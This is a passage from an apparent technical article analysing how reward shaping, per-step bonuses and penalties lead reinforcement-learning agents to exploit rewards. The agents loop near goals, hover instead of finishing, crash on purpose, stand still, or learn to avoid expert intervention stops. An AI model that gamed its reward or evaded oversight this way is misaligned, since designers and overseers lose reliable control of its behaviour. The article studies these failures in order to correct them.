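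The agents trained for 500 million steps, and the exploit appeared only after about 300 million, when the training reward climbed steeply while success and path efficiency dropped. A 200-million-step run with no sign of the exploit would therefore have been little evidence that the reward was sound. The group that designed the reward had reported better navigation with it. Yadav and colleagues suspect that earlier researchers missed the flaw because it shows up only in large enough training runs. An agent also has to find the goal reliably before it can benefit much from a term that applies only in the last metre.

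Yadav and colleagues corrected the reward by defining an adjusted angle, θ̂, that equals the real angle inside the circle and π outside it. The shaping term is the reduction in θ̂ on each step. An agent that enters facing away gets nothing for entering and then earns π by turning around. If it walks out again, θ̂ jumps from 0 back to π and the agent loses the π it earned. Turning around outside the circle doesn't change θ̂, so a complete loop yields only the step penalties.

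The value outside the circle is π, the largest possible angle, so entering the circle never incurs a penalty. If the outside value were 0, an agent that entered while facing away would lose up to π, and the term would discourage the approach it is meant to encourage.

With the corrected reward, the best agent succeeded in 82.0% of test episodes, compared with 76.5% under the original. Path efficiency, a score that gives full credit only for successes by the shortest route, rose from 44.1 to 58.7. These figures probably understate the harm done by the exploit. Yadav and colleagues evaluated agents every 25 million steps and reported the version with the highest success rate on the test buildings, so 76.5% is the best result under the original reward, not the success rate after the exploit came to dominate the agent's behavior.

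In an earlier comparison with a smaller image-processing network, correcting the reward hardly changed the success rate (60.6% before, 59.9% after) but raised path efficiency from 27.9 to 33.5. This would fit agents that waste time near the goal before stopping, like the agent that loops first and finishes late.

### Other ways to lose the charge for retreat

A developer can remove the penalty for retreat by accident. Suppose a reward function adds 1 for each metre of approach and subtracts 1 for each metre of retreat. Developers often limit all rewards to a fixed range to keep training stable. If that range is 0 to 1, retreat is no longer penalised and the reward becomes the one-sided formula.

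A reward range of −1 to 1 is balanced for an agent that moves at most one metre per step. But suppose a robot climbs a five-metre slope towards its goal in five steps and can slide back down in one step. It receives 5 for the climb and −1 for the slide, so each round trip gives it a net reward of 4. Limiting the distance instead of the reward doesn't cause this problem. If the designer treats every distance above 10 metres as 10, each state still has a single potential, so the agent loses by retreating whatever it gained by approaching.

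Restricting when a reward applies can have the same effect as the one-metre circle. For example, a designer might count changes in distance only while a robot faces the goal, to encourage it to look where it is going. The robot can walk five metres forward and earn 5, turn around, walk back without a penalty and start again. The designer can fix this as Yadav and colleagues did, by assigning a potential to the states where the reward was not supposed to apply, so that entering or leaving them also changes the reward.

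Resetting the stored distance can also create an exploit. A program that rewards progress usually stores the robot's last distance from its target and compares it with the new one. If the robot loses sight of the target, the program may discard the stored distance and start again when the target reappears. A robot that moves from 10 metres away to 2 earns a reward of 8. It can then look away, return to 10 metres without a penalty, look back and approach again for another 8.

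Changing targets can create the same loop. Suppose a robot can choose between two targets 12 metres apart. It starts 10 metres from target A and walks to within 2 metres of it, which earns a reward of 8. It then selects target B, which is 10 metres away. If the program starts measuring progress from 10, the robot can earn another 8 by approaching B, then switch back to A and repeat the cycle indefinitely. To prevent this, the designer can treat the selected target as part of the state and apply the potential to the switch as well. Selecting B then raises the distance from 2 to 10 and gives a reward of -8.

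### When the charge for retreat leaves out the discount

The distance term in Yadav and colleagues' reward is a plain difference:

F(s, s′) = Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = d(s) − d(s′),

where d is the distance to the goal. Designers use this form often, and people sometimes call it potential-based. It is exactly potential-based only when γ = 1, because it lacks the factor γ in front of Φ(s′). For γ below 1, an agent that passes through distances d₀, d₁, d₂, … collects a discounted total of

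d₀ − (1 − γ)(d₁ + γd₂ + γ²d₃ + …).

The weights 1 − γ, (1 − γ)γ, (1 − γ)γ² and so on add up to 1, so the subtracted part is an average of the later distances, with more weight on the early ones. An agent that reaches the goal counts as at distance 0 from then on. The total depends on what the agent does, but it cannot exceed the starting distance.

This limit removes most of the incentive to loop. Suppose the agent moves closer by δ over k steps, moves back over the next k steps and repeats this for ever. To keep the sum simple, let the whole payment or charge fall at the start of each half of the loop. The discounted total is

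δ − γ^kδ + γ^(2k)δ − γ^(3k)δ + … = δ ÷ (1 + γ^k).

The result is positive because each gain comes k steps before the loss that cancels it. But an agent that approaches by δ and stays there earns the full δ, which is more. Spreading the payments evenly over the k steps shrinks both totals by the same factor, so the comparison doesn't change. This holds in general because the average in the formula above is an average distance, and oscillating can't make it lower than staying at the closest point does.

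The table uses γ = 0.99 and the same simplification for both kinds of reward.

| Steps each way | Oscillating, one-sided bonus | Oscillating, plain difference | Approaching and staying, either reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.3δ | 0.50δ | δ |
| 3 | 17.1δ | 0.51δ | δ |
| 10 | 5.5δ | 0.53δ | δ |
| 50 | 1.6δ | 0.62δ | δ |

The two-cell loop in MiniGrid corresponds to the row with three steps each way. With δ = 0.118, the loop is worth 2.0 under the one-sided bonus and would be worth about 0.06 under a plain difference.

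The corrected angle term in the image-navigation reward is also a plain difference, so the same limit applies. With seven steps each way and γ = 0.99, the agent could earn at most about 1.6 before step penalties by turning towards the goal and walking out again, however many times it repeated this. Stopping correctly, by comparison, earns up to 10.

A shaping reward equal to the plain difference in distance can still affect whether an agent waits or takes a detour. Suppose a wall separates the agent from a goal two metres away, and the only way around leads six metres farther from the goal and then eight metres towards it, at one metre per step. Waiting at the wall earns no shaping reward. With γ = 0.99, the detour earns about 1.4, because the agent ends up closer and the delay matters little. With γ = 0.9, the penalties on the way out outweigh the later gains, and the detour loses about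 1.7. The reward for reaching the goal would then have to exceed about 6.5 to make the detour worthwhile.

Putting γ back in front of Φ(s′) removes this distortion. Waiting at the wall forever and walking around it both earn a discounted shaping total of 2, so the agent's choice between them depends on the base reward for reaching the goal. The agent still receives a penalty for each step away from the goal, but the rewards for approaching it again make up for that penalty. A designer therefore doesn't have to remove the penalty for retreat to make detours worthwhile.

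## Per-step rewards that make agents delay or hasten the end of an episode

A per-step reward accumulates for as long as the episode lasts, whatever the agent does. By contrast, an agent usually has to keep doing something to exploit a repeatable bonus or a one-sided progress reward. Designers may add a small positive reward per step to encourage a walking robot to stay upright, or a small negative one to discourage a delivery robot from dawdling. Either can give the agent a reason to end the episode later or sooner than it otherwise would.

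### The same constant in two kinds of task

Suppose a designer adds a constant c to the reward on every step. In a task that never ends, every behaviour collects the same extra amount:

c + γc + γ²c + … = c ÷ (1 − γ).

The constant therefore can't change which behaviour is best. If the agent can end the episode, however, the extra payments stop when it does. Let the episode end on step T, and let that last step pay whatever the ending is worth instead of c. The extra total is then

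c(1 − γ^(T−1)) ÷ (1 − γ),

which depends on T. With γ = 0.99 and c = 0.1, an episode that ends on step 20 collects about 1.7, and one that never ends collects 10. The constant would be potential-based only if the last step paid out the missing c ÷ (1 − γ), because terminal states must have zero potential.

### When waiting beats finishing

Let the goal pay R and end the episode. An agent that gets there on step T earns

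c(1 − γ^(T−1)) ÷ (1 − γ) + γ^(T−1)R,

and an agent that never finishes earns c ÷ (1 − γ). Subtracting the first from the second leaves

γ^(T−1) × [c ÷ (1 − γ) − R].

An agent gets a higher return by never finishing the episode whenever c ÷ (1 − γ), the discounted value of collecting the per-step reward c forever, is greater than the goal reward R. With γ = 0.99 and c = 0.1, this is true for any goal reward below 10.

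The distance to the goal appears only in the factor in front, so it doesn't affect the decision. An agent one step from the goal faces the same choice as an agent a thousand steps away, whereas with a repeatable bonus, the safe limit fell as the goal got farther away. If R is 9, waiting one more step earns 0.1, but delaying the goal reduces the value of its reward by 1% of 9, or 0.09. The agent gains by waiting, and it faces the same choice on the next step.

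The break-even goal reward is 1 when γ is 0.9, 10 when γ is 0.99 and 100 when γ is 0.999. A designer who raises γ so that the agent gives more weight to a distant goal therefore also raises the goal reward needed to make finishing worthwhile. Many tasks give a reward of 1 for success, and at γ = 0.99 a per-step reward of just over 0.01 is then enough for the agent to earn more by never finishing. With a time limit, an agent that knows how many steps remain waits until the last moment to finish.

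### When failing beats finishing

Now let every step before the last cost p. Reaching the goal on step T is worth

γ^(T−1)R − p(1 − γ^(T−1)) ÷ (1 − γ).

Suppose the per-step penalty is p = 0.1, the discount factor is γ = 0.99, and a goal worth 10 is 100 steps away. The discounted goal reward is 3.7 and the discounted penalties total 6.3, so the trip's return is about −2.6. If reaching the goal is the only way to end the episode, the penalty works as intended. Standing still forever gives a return of −10, so the agent should go to the goal quickly.

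The problem arises when the episode can also end in failure. An agent that crashes on the first step and receives a penalty of K earns −K, which is better than the trip if K is less than 2.6. With no crash penalty, crashing beats travelling to any goal that is 70 or more steps away. A crash penalty of at least p ÷ (1 − γ), which is 10 here, rules this out at every distance, since no trip to the goal can be worth less than −10. But a penalty that large can make the agent unwilling to risk moving.

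An agent can also learn to crash when reaching the goal would earn more. With the goal 20 steps away, a skilled agent earns about 6.5 by going there. An agent that hasn't yet learned the way and wanders for 100 steps loses 6.3, so it does better by crashing and losing only 1. It then gets no practice at reaching the goal, like the agent that got stuck looping.

A game that went viral on the Chinese web seems to have worked this way. The newsletter ChinAI's *The AI Wolf Refuses to Play the Game* summarises a Chinese press article about it. A wolf earned 10 points for catching a sheep, lost 1 for hitting a boulder and lost 0.1 for each second of delay. After a first round of training, the wolves ran into the boulders. A failed 20-second chase loses 2 points, twice as many as hitting a boulder, but hunting still scores better on average if more than one such chase in ten succeeds. The designer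 blamed too little training, and the wolf did learn to catch sheep with more. The point values and the eventual recovery both suggest a learning trap, though the account is second-hand and has no published experiment behind it.

### Rewards that are higher near the goal

Many designers give the agent a reward such as 1 − d or a penalty of −d on every step, where d is its distance from the goal. The two differ by a constant of 1 per step, so they are equivalent in a task that never ends. In a task that ends at the goal, the reward can lead the agent to delay the end of the episode, while the penalty can lead it to hasten the end.

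For example, a robot starts one metre from its goal and moves 5 centimetres per step. It receives a reward of 5 for reaching the goal and −1 for crashing, and either outcome ends the episode. The discount factor γ is 0.99. The table shows the return for three behaviours.

| Behaviour | Base reward only | With 1 − d per step | With −d per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go straight to the goal | 4.1 | 12.6 | −4.8 |
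| Stop 10 cm short and stay there | 0 | 82.7 | −17.3 |
| Crash on the first step | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Under the base reward, going to the goal is better than hovering beside it or crashing. Adding 1 − d makes hovering by far the best of the three, and adding −d makes crashing the best. The constant 1 adds 100 to the return of a robot that hovers forever, about 17 if the robot goes to the goal, and nothing if it crashes at once.

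Raising the goal reward would fix both columns. A goal reward of a little under 10 is enough with the penalty, but the positive version needs about 90 because an agent hovering at 10 centimetres receives 0.9 on every step.

*SCoCaT* (2026), a paper on spacecraft docking, proves the simplest version of this result. If docking earns no reward and ends all later reward, a spacecraft that hovers at the edge of the goal for a positive reward always does better than one that docks, because docking gives up the reward it would have earned by continuing to hover.

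A reward learned from people can have the same effect, even if no one writes a distance formula. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a 2018 study by Ibarz and colleagues, in which agents played Atari games for learned rewards. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent has to climb a ladder on the way to a key, and in the version described, completing the level ends the game. The learned reward gave credit for states from which success looked likely, including the top rung of the ladder, and the agent stayed there indefinitely. By the definitions used here, this learned reward replaced the base reward instead of adding to it, but the agent made the same choice as the hovering spacecraft.

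### Robot arms that always hit the pillars

Hao (2026), in *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*, trained a simulated robot arm with rewards that could have encouraged it to end episodes early. The arm had to reach a goal past two pillars that it could not see. On every step it received a penalty equal to its distance to the goal in metres plus 0.05. Touching a pillar added a penalty of 0.2, and reaching the goal earned 5. Hao was studying the effect of an additional penalty for coming close to the pillars.

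In preliminary runs, touching a pillar ended the episode. Without the additional penalty, training collapsed until the arm collided in every episode. For the main experiments, Hao instead let the arm pass through the pillars, with a penalty of 0.2 per step. The paper calls the collapse "a failure to learn" and doesn't attribute it to the distance reward or to any other cause.

The distance reward could explain it, but probably not by making collisions optimal. In the main experiments, arms trained without the additional penalty had an average return of 3.27, so reaching the goal was clearly better than colliding early. Arms trained with another version of the reward, which had no bonus for arriving, had a return of −2.27. If collisions ended the episode under that version, hitting the first pillar could well have been the better choice, since the arm would have received a penalty of 0.2 but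 avoided the negative rewards for all the remaining steps. Hao doesn't give the exact reward used in the preliminary runs, so it isn't certain which case applies.

A learning trap is more plausible. An untrained arm that stays 0.4 metres from its goal loses 0.45 per step, or 45 over a full episode of 100 steps. If it hits a pillar on the fifth step, ending the episode, it loses less than 2.5. Early in training, colliding would therefore score much better than exploring.

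The layout of the task could instead explain the collisions. For every goal that Hao used, the straight line from the start passes through at least one pillar. Hao also tested a conventional controller with its avoidance switched off, and it collided in every episode simply by heading for the goal. An arm that had learned only to approach the goal would have the same 100% collision rate with no incentive to end the episode early. Repeating the preliminary runs with a constant added to every step that makes the per-step reward positive could separate the explanations. This would remove any gain from colliding early while leaving the pillars in the way, although a large constant would give the arm an incentive to hover.

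### Survival bonuses and walkers that stand still

The best-known survival bonuses come from a set of simulated walking robots that researchers have used for years to compare learning algorithms. *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning* (Mania, Guy and Recht, 2018) reports that the standard rewards for four of these robots include a constant for every step on which the robot hasn't fallen. The humanoid gets 5 per step, so if it stands still for a full episode of 1,000 steps, it earns 5,000 minus a small penalty for the effort of balancing.

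Mania and colleagues trained these robots by random search, which makes small random changes to a policy's parameters and moves towards the changes that raise the return. With the bonus in place, the search found policies that stood still for the whole episode. They describe these policies as likely local optima, and their results support this. Their best humanoid policies walked and had an average return above 11,500, more than twice the return from standing still. But a humanoid that tries to walk and falls after 100 time steps loses 4,500 in survival bonuses, so small changes from standing still tend to lower its return.

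They subtracted the bonus during training and restored it for evaluation, so that they could compare their scores with other people's. They suspected that the bonus was meant to help a different kind of learner, whose policies choose actions partly at random. Such a policy keeps the robot moving whether or not moving increases the total reward, and the bonus helps it learn not to fall.

The bonus had also made published scores hard to interpret. Earlier researchers had measured how long an algorithm took to reach a return of 2,500 or 5,280 on the humanoid. A humanoid that stands still passes 2,500 and comes close to 5,280, so Mania and colleagues used a threshold of 6,000 instead.

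The standard reward for a current version of the one-legged hopper still includes a survival bonus, according to Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*. They study reward functions written by language models and warn that repeated per-step bonuses in such functions can favour longer episodes or a delayed ending.

### Learned rewards that are always positive or always negative

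Some programs learn a reward from an expert's demonstrations. In adversarial imitation learning, a network called the discriminator gives each step a score D between 0 and 1, which is higher when the step is more like the expert's. The agent's reward is a function of D. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) noticed in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* that the common choices of function have a fixed sign. The reward −log(1 − D) is never negative, so it acts partly as a survival bonus, and log(D) is never positive, so it acts partly as a time penalty.

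In an example with two states and a goal, the expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. An agent copies this but goes back once, from 2 to 1 and then to 2 again, before reaching the goal. The step back never occurs in the demonstrations, so an ideal discriminator gives it D = 0, and its reward is 0. The step from 1 to 2 makes up half of the expert's steps and half of the agent's, so D is ½. The step to the goal makes up half of the expert's steps but only a quarter of the agent's, so D is ⅔. The rewards for these two steps are about 0.30 and 0.48 (using base-10 logarithms).

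With γ = 0.99, the expert's route earns 0.77 and the detour earns 1.06. The agent gets nothing for going back, but it collects the reward for the step from 1 to 2 a second time. The detour would earn less than the expert's route only if that reward were below about 0.01. The example shows that the reward can favour loitering even when the discriminator is correct about every step. It doesn't prove that training ends in a loop, because the discriminator keeps changing as the agent does.

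Two experiments isolate the effect of the reward's sign. In the first, Kostrikov and colleagues replaced the discriminator with one that always output 0.5, which made the reward a positive constant. The one-legged hopper still reached about a third of the expert's score without any information from the demonstrations, because staying upright is a large part of that task. In the second, a robot arm had to reach one of three blocks as fast as possible. With 600 human demonstrations and the always-positive reward, the arm completely failed to imitate the expert.

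Always-negative rewards encourage the agent to end the episode early, and rewards that can take either sign can do the same. One popular imitation learning method uses the reward log(D) − log(1 − D), where D is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that the behavior came from the expert. At the start of training, the discriminator easily tells the agent from the expert, so most rewards are negative and the agent often learns to end the episode early instead of imitating the expert.

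This happens because these methods treat everything after the end of an episode as worth zero, which is the worst possible outcome if an agent's rewards are all positive and the best if they are all negative. Kostrikov and colleagues add an artificial state that follows the end of each episode and repeats forever, and the discriminator learns a reward for that state too. If the expert finishes and the agent doesn't, finishing itself now earns a reward. With this change, the robot arm quickly learned to reach the blocks.

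Later work found limits to the repair. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls the two faults survival bias and termination bias. It argues that the added state doesn't handle tasks where an episode can end in several ways, only some of which complete the task. In its experiments, a version of the repaired method also needed more data than the original imitation method. *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021) adds that the repaired method turns a task of limited length into one that never ends, and that programmers have to modify each environment to include the added state.

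### Time limits and other early endings

All these calculations depend on what the agent expects to lose when an episode ends. Many algorithms learn an estimate v(s) of the return from each state s. After a step that gives a reward r and leads to s′, they move the estimate towards r + γv(s′). If the step ends the task, no further reward follows, so the target is just r. When an episode stops because time has run out, an algorithm could use either target. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) argue in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* that the right choice depends on the task.

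If the time limit is part of the task, no reward follows it, but the agent has to know how much time is left. Pardo and colleagues trained the hopper with a limit of 300 steps. When they told it the remaining time, it learned to throw itself forward just before the end to gain distance. Without that information, and with γ = 1, it stayed in place and collected the survival bonus.

If the time limit only serves to restart training, the algorithm should still count v(s′) after the last step. Pardo and colleagues call this partial-episode bootstrapping. A hopper trained this way in 200-step episodes learned to keep hopping for at least a million steps.

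The correct treatment can make an existing exploit stronger. Take a reward of 0.1 per step, γ = 0.99 and a limit of 100 steps, and suppose that the agent stands still throughout and can't tell the time. One step in a hundred then runs into the limit. If the algorithm treats this as a real ending, its estimate for standing still settles where

v = 0.1 + 0.99 × 0.99 × v,

which is about 5. (The second 0.99 is the chance that the episode continues.) If the algorithm counts what would have followed, the estimate is 10. A goal worth 7 looks better than standing still in the first case and worse in the second. An agent that was finishing may therefore stop doing so after a developer corrects the handling of time limits, although the fault was in the reward all along.

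The first case isn't stable either. Pardo and colleagues point out that how often an agent meets the time limit depends on its own behaviour. Once an agent starts going to the goal, it no longer runs out of time. Waiting one more step before finishing then looks worth 0.1 + 0.99 × 7 = 7.03, slightly more than finishing now, so the agent may drift back to waiting. With a penalty per step, treating the limit as a real ending has the opposite effect. The total penalty for standing still looks about half as large as it should, because the agent counts no penalties after the limit.

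Developers also end episodes early for safety, which can act as a penalty even if the reward function doesn't include one. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) describes fine-tuning a policy while an expert watches and stops it when necessary. When the algorithm treated these stops as real endings, the policy learned to prioritize avoiding them over everything else, and its success rate collapsed. This happened even with the fine-tuning reward fixed at zero, because a stop cut off everything the policy could otherwise have earned. The fix was to end the episode but still count the value of the next state.

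The docking study found a similar effect in a version of the task where reaching the goal doesn't end the episode and the reward per step is slightly higher at the goal than for hovering. Its training method treats each broken safety rule as a chance that the episode ends, and the spacecraft broke a speed limit on every step of its approach. For example, if the reward per step is 1 at the goal and 0.99 for hovering, and γ is 0.99, staying at the goal is worth 100 and hovering is worth 99. Even a 1% chance of the episode ending on each step at the goal would reduce the goal's value to about 50. *SCoCaT* therefore attributes the hovering in this version to the terminations and not to the shaping reward, which on its own favoured the goal.

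## Penalties that teach agents to do nothing

A penalty on every step gives an agent a reason to end the episode, even by failing. Penalties on particular actions, such as bumping into someone or using energy, can instead give it a reason not to act, because standing still avoids most of them.

An inaction optimum and a learning trap both leave the agent motionless. In a learning trap, a skilled agent would earn more by doing the task, so longer training or a better starting policy may help. Neither helps with an inaction optimum, where even an agent that learns perfectly will stand still.

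### A walk that costs more than waiting

Kwiatkowski, Pettré and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Function Design for Crowd Simulation via Reinforcement Learning*, trained simulated pedestrians for uses such as video games. People tend to walk in the way that takes the least energy, so the researchers considered using energy as the penalty. In their model, a person moving at v metres per second uses

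e_s + e_w v²

joules per second for each kilogram of body mass. Typical values are 2.23 for e_s, which a person uses even when standing, and 1.26 for e_w, which sets the cost of moving. Covering a distance d takes d/v seconds, so the whole walk costs

(e_s + e_w v²) × d/v = d(e_s/v + e_w v).

A slow walker spends too long on the way, and a fast one spends too much on speed. The cost is lowest where its derivative with respect to v is zero, which means e_s/v² = e_w. The cheapest speed is therefore

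v* = √(e_s/e_w) ≈ 1.33 metres per second,

an ordinary walking pace. At that speed the two terms in the bracket are equal, and the walk costs 2d√(e_s e_w), or about 3.35 joules per kilogram for each metre.

Suppose the agent loses reward equal to the energy it uses until it arrives or time runs out. Standing still until a time limit of T seconds costs e_s T. Walking is cheaper only if e_s T > 2d√(e_s e_w), which simplifies to

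T > 2d/v*.

The walk takes d/v* seconds, so the episode must last more than twice that long. Episodes in the study lasted 20 seconds.

| Distance to goal | Time to walk there | Energy to walk (J/kg) | Energy to stand for 20 s (J/kg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 3.8 s | 16.8 | 44.6 |
| 10 m | 7.5 s | 33.5 | 44.6 |
| 13.3 m | 10 s | 44.6 | 44.6 |
| 20 m | 15 s | 67.1 | 44.6 |

An agent has time to walk about 26 metres, but beyond 13.3 metres it does better to stay where it is.

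A longer time limit would help, but Kwiatkowski and colleagues object that it slows training and that trip times are hard to predict in a crowd. Discounting also limits what a longer episode can achieve. The study uses steps of a tenth of a second, so with γ = 0.99, the discounted energy use from standing still forever is only about 22 joules per kilogram. Once the goal is more than about 11 metres away, walking there at any constant speed uses more than that. Adding the 20-second limit reduces this distance to about 8 metres.

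### Charging for an unfinished trip

Kwiatkowski and colleagues tried two penalties for agents that hadn't arrived when time ran out. One is 3.35 per metre of remaining distance, which is the reward an agent loses by walking a clear, straight path at the optimal speed. An agent loses more per metre in a dense crowd, so it may do better to stop there and accept the penalty. With γ = 0.99, discounting also reduces a penalty on step 200 to 13% of its size as valued at the start, or about 0.45 per metre.

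The other penalty uses the agent's average speed towards the goal to estimate the energy it still needs to get there. An agent that has barely moved has an average near zero, so its estimated travel time and its penalty become very large, which destabilizes training. An agent that has moved away from the goal has a negative average and would receive a bonus. The researchers therefore set a minimum speed of 0.1 metres per second for the estimate. At that speed, the energy formula gives about 22 per remaining metre, nearly seven times the rate under the first penalty.

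These penalties were tested on agents that had already learned to reach their goals in an earlier stage of training with a different reward. The agents started around a circle, and each had to cross to the opposite side.

| Reward after the switch | What the agents did |
|---|---|
| Energy use alone, γ = 0.99 | Soon stood still for the whole episode |
| Energy use and a reward for arriving, γ = 0.99 | Soon stood still for the whole episode |
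| Energy use and the average-speed penalty, γ = 0.99 | Kept walking, with much lower success |
| Energy use and the optimal-speed penalty, γ = 0.99 | Approached the goal slowly |
| Energy use alone, γ = 1 | Kept their earlier performance |

A learning trap can't easily explain the first two rows, because these agents were already skilled when they stopped. The last row shows that discounting was responsible, but it doesn't prove that walking was optimal without it. Agents trained with the researchers' full reward used about 50 joules per kilogram on this task, and standing still for 20 seconds uses about 45. The undiscounted agents may have kept walking because slowing down a little increases the energy used over the trip, and only stopping altogether reduces it.

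The most effective addition was a reward of 2√(e_s e_w) for each metre of progress. An agent walking straight towards its goal then receives, per second,

−e_s − e_w v² + 2√(e_s e_w) v = −(√e_s − √e_w v)².

This term is zero at v* and negative at every other speed, including zero. Walking at v* is therefore best for any discount factor. Kwiatkowski and colleagues trained agents from scratch with and without this term in five crowd layouts. They scored the agents by energy use plus the average-speed penalty, so lower was better. Scores ranged from 451 to 463 without the term, because the agents stood still, and from 67 to 108 with it.

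### When a beginner loses by trying

In a learning trap, the agent's skill decides whether acting pays. Suppose reaching the goal earns R, crashing costs C, and every attempt costs E in effort. Standing still earns nothing. If an attempt succeeds with probability q and otherwise ends in a crash, its expected return is

qR − (1 − q)C − E.

This is positive when q(R + C) > C + E, so an attempt pays only if

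q > (C + E) ÷ (R + C).

With R = 10, C = 10 and E = 1, the break-even success probability is 11/20, or 0.55. Reducing the crash penalty C to 1 lowers it to 2/11, or about 0.18. The table keeps R = 10 and E = 1.

| Crash penalty | Break-even success probability | Value of an attempt at 30% success | Value of an attempt at 90% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 2 | 8 |
| 1 | 0.18 | 1.3 | 7.9 |
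| 10 | 0.55 | −5 | 7 |
| 50 | 0.85 | −33 | 3 |
| 100 | 0.92 | −68 | −2 |

If the best possible agent succeeds 90% of the time, penalties of 10 and 50 create a learning trap for a beginner that succeeds 30% of the time. A penalty of 100 creates an inaction optimum, because even the best agent averages a negative return when it tries. An effort cost of R or more also creates an inaction optimum, even with no crash penalty.

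An agent that starts below the break-even point can still learn the task. Each failed attempt makes it less likely to try again but also gives it practice. It will succeed if its success rate passes the break-even point before it stops trying. A high penalty makes this less likely, because the agent needs a higher success rate to break even and each failure reduces its chance of trying again by more.

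Penalizing the agent for standing still lowers the break-even probability. If the penalty for idling totals I over the episode, the break-even probability becomes (C + E − I) ÷ (R + C). With C = 10 and I = 5, it falls from 0.55 to 0.30. If I is more than C + E, it falls below zero, and the agent prefers even a certain crash to standing still.

### Raising the penalty until agents stop

In *Understanding reinforcement learned crowds*, Kwiatkowski, Kalogeiton and colleagues (2022) varied the collision penalty while keeping the task the same. When 12 agents had to cross a circle, they reached their goals reliably with a penalty of around −0.05 for each step in contact with another agent or an obstacle, and less often when the penalty was much larger or smaller.

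In a second layout, 50 agents had to cross two intersecting corridors, and the researchers raised the collision penalty as far as −20. Most agents then stood still. If the other reward terms were the same as elsewhere in the study, the penalty for a single step of contact was twice the size of the reward for arriving. Agents that stood still also lost about 1 per step under a term meant to keep them at a comfortable speed. Training apparently favored this steady loss over the risk of a collision.

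Energy use was lowest at the penalty of −20, so a designer who looked only at energy and collisions would have chosen the setting at which most agents never set off. Kwiatkowski and colleagues attribute this inactivity to the relatively short time limit, as the inequality above would suggest. In other runs of the same task, one group walked efficiently to its destination while the other never moved. Energy use was again low, but the success rate levelled off at 50%.

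A collision penalty can also be too high for one part of a task and too low for another. *Imagined Potential Games* (2024) describes agents that had to pass one another in a narrow hallway. With a high penalty, they kept so far from the walls that they wouldn't enter the hallway. With a low penalty, they collided on purpose to escape the negative rewards that built up while they backed out to let others pass.

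Good penalty weights are harder to find when there are several penalties. Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, trained a video-game character to reach a goal while meeting up to three requirements: looking at a marker 90% of the time, staying out of lava 99% of the time and avoiding running out of energy 99% of the time. They penalized every step that broke a requirement and tried every combination of seven weights per penalty, ranging from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the main reward.

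| Requirements | Training runs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Looking at the marker | 7 | All met the requirement, and many also did the task well |
| Marker and lava | 49 | 2 met both and did the task well |
| Marker, lava and energy | 343 | None met all three and did the task well |

With two requirements, the successful pairs of weights were 0.10 with 2.0 and 0.25 with 1.0. Not all of the other runs ended in inaction. When the weights were too low, agents ignored the requirements, and when they were too high, the penalties distracted them from the goal. The researchers trained each combination only once, so a few may have failed by bad luck, and the coarse grid may have missed a good setting between its points. But most designers would try far fewer than 343 runs.

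### Penalizing the agent for standing still

Designers who find an agent standing still often add a penalty for that too. Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2022), in *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End*, trained a four-legged robot to reach a target within six seconds. The robot received its task reward only during the last second, but was penalized throughout for effort, collisions and abrupt movements. Discounting made later penalties count less, so the robot waited as long as it could and then ran to the target.

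With γ = 0.99, a penalty that arrives 200 steps later counts for 13% as much, so waiting and then sprinting can be worthwhile even if the sprint takes seven times the effort. Rudin and colleagues added a penalty of 1 whenever the robot moved slower than 0.1 metres per second while more than half a metre from its target.

*Sight Over Site* (Kuhlmann, Wolfram et al., 2025) used a similar penalty for an inspection robot, which had 100 steps to find a position from which it could see a target. The robot rotated in place until time ran out, exploiting a positive reward for facing the target rather than avoiding a penalty.

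The reward values may have created a learning trap. The robot received up to 0.2 per step for facing the target, minus a step penalty of 0.05, and a penalty of 10 for running out of time. Without discounting, it could earn about 5 in total by staying still. Success earned 10 plus 2.5 for each metre of progress, or about 15 for the average trip of 2.1 metres, while a collision carried a penalty of 10. Ignoring the smaller terms, moving was better than staying still only if the robot succeeded more than about 60% of the time.

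Kuhlmann and colleagues added a penalty of 0.5 for each step on which the robot had stayed within about 9 centimetres of its last three positions. They report that this helped the robot when it was stuck in place. But the penalty also lowered the return for staying in place from about 5 to about −43, well below the −10 for crashing at once. A robot that couldn't find a viewpoint would therefore have got a higher return by driving into a wall. The trained robot succeeded in 81% of test episodes, with any collision counted as a failure, which suggests that this didn't become a serious problem here.

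A penalty for standing still is another non-potential term. An agent that waits ten steps before doing the task receives ten more penalties than one that starts immediately, and no later shaping reward offsets them. When doing nothing is the optimal policy, the designer wants the penalty to change which behaviour is best, which a potential-based term cannot do. A potential-based term might still help when the optimal policy is already the right one but the agent is stuck doing nothing during learning.

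The progress reward in the 2023 crowd study could change the best behaviour because it equals the plain difference in distance, which isn't exactly potential-based. With the exact potential-based version, standing still would have remained the best behaviour for distant goals in an endless episode with γ = 0.99.

Each new term can also create a new exploit:

- **A penalty on waiting:** *MAPPER* (2020), a system that plans paths for several robots, charges 0.1 for a move and 0.5 for a wait. Moving back and forth would avoid most of the waiting penalty, and the reward also contains a penalty of 0.3 for oscillating. If this is added to the cost of the move, a robot with nowhere to go pays 0.4 for pacing and 0.5 for waiting, so pacing is still cheaper.
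- **A reward for keeping to a preferred speed:** The 2023 crowd study warns that one such term, combined with a progress reward, leads agents to take longer routes at their preferred speed when they should slow down. They behave rather like the bicycle that rode in circles.
- **A minimum reward on every step:** The agents in *Imagined Potential Games* stood still when the reward for approaching the goal was smaller than the energy cost. The solution included a minimum reward of 0.01 for every step an agent stays alive. This can remove the penalty for retreat and bring back the one-sided progress reward, with a small survival bonus as well.

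These penalties also apply when waiting is the right thing to do. In one layout from the 2023 study, a car-like obstacle blocks the way until it moves. Agents trained to save energy waited for it or walked behind it, while agents whose reward encouraged progress and penalized only excessive speed rushed to pass in front. A penalty for standing still would have pushed the energy-saving agents towards rushing too.

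### Setting a limit instead of a price

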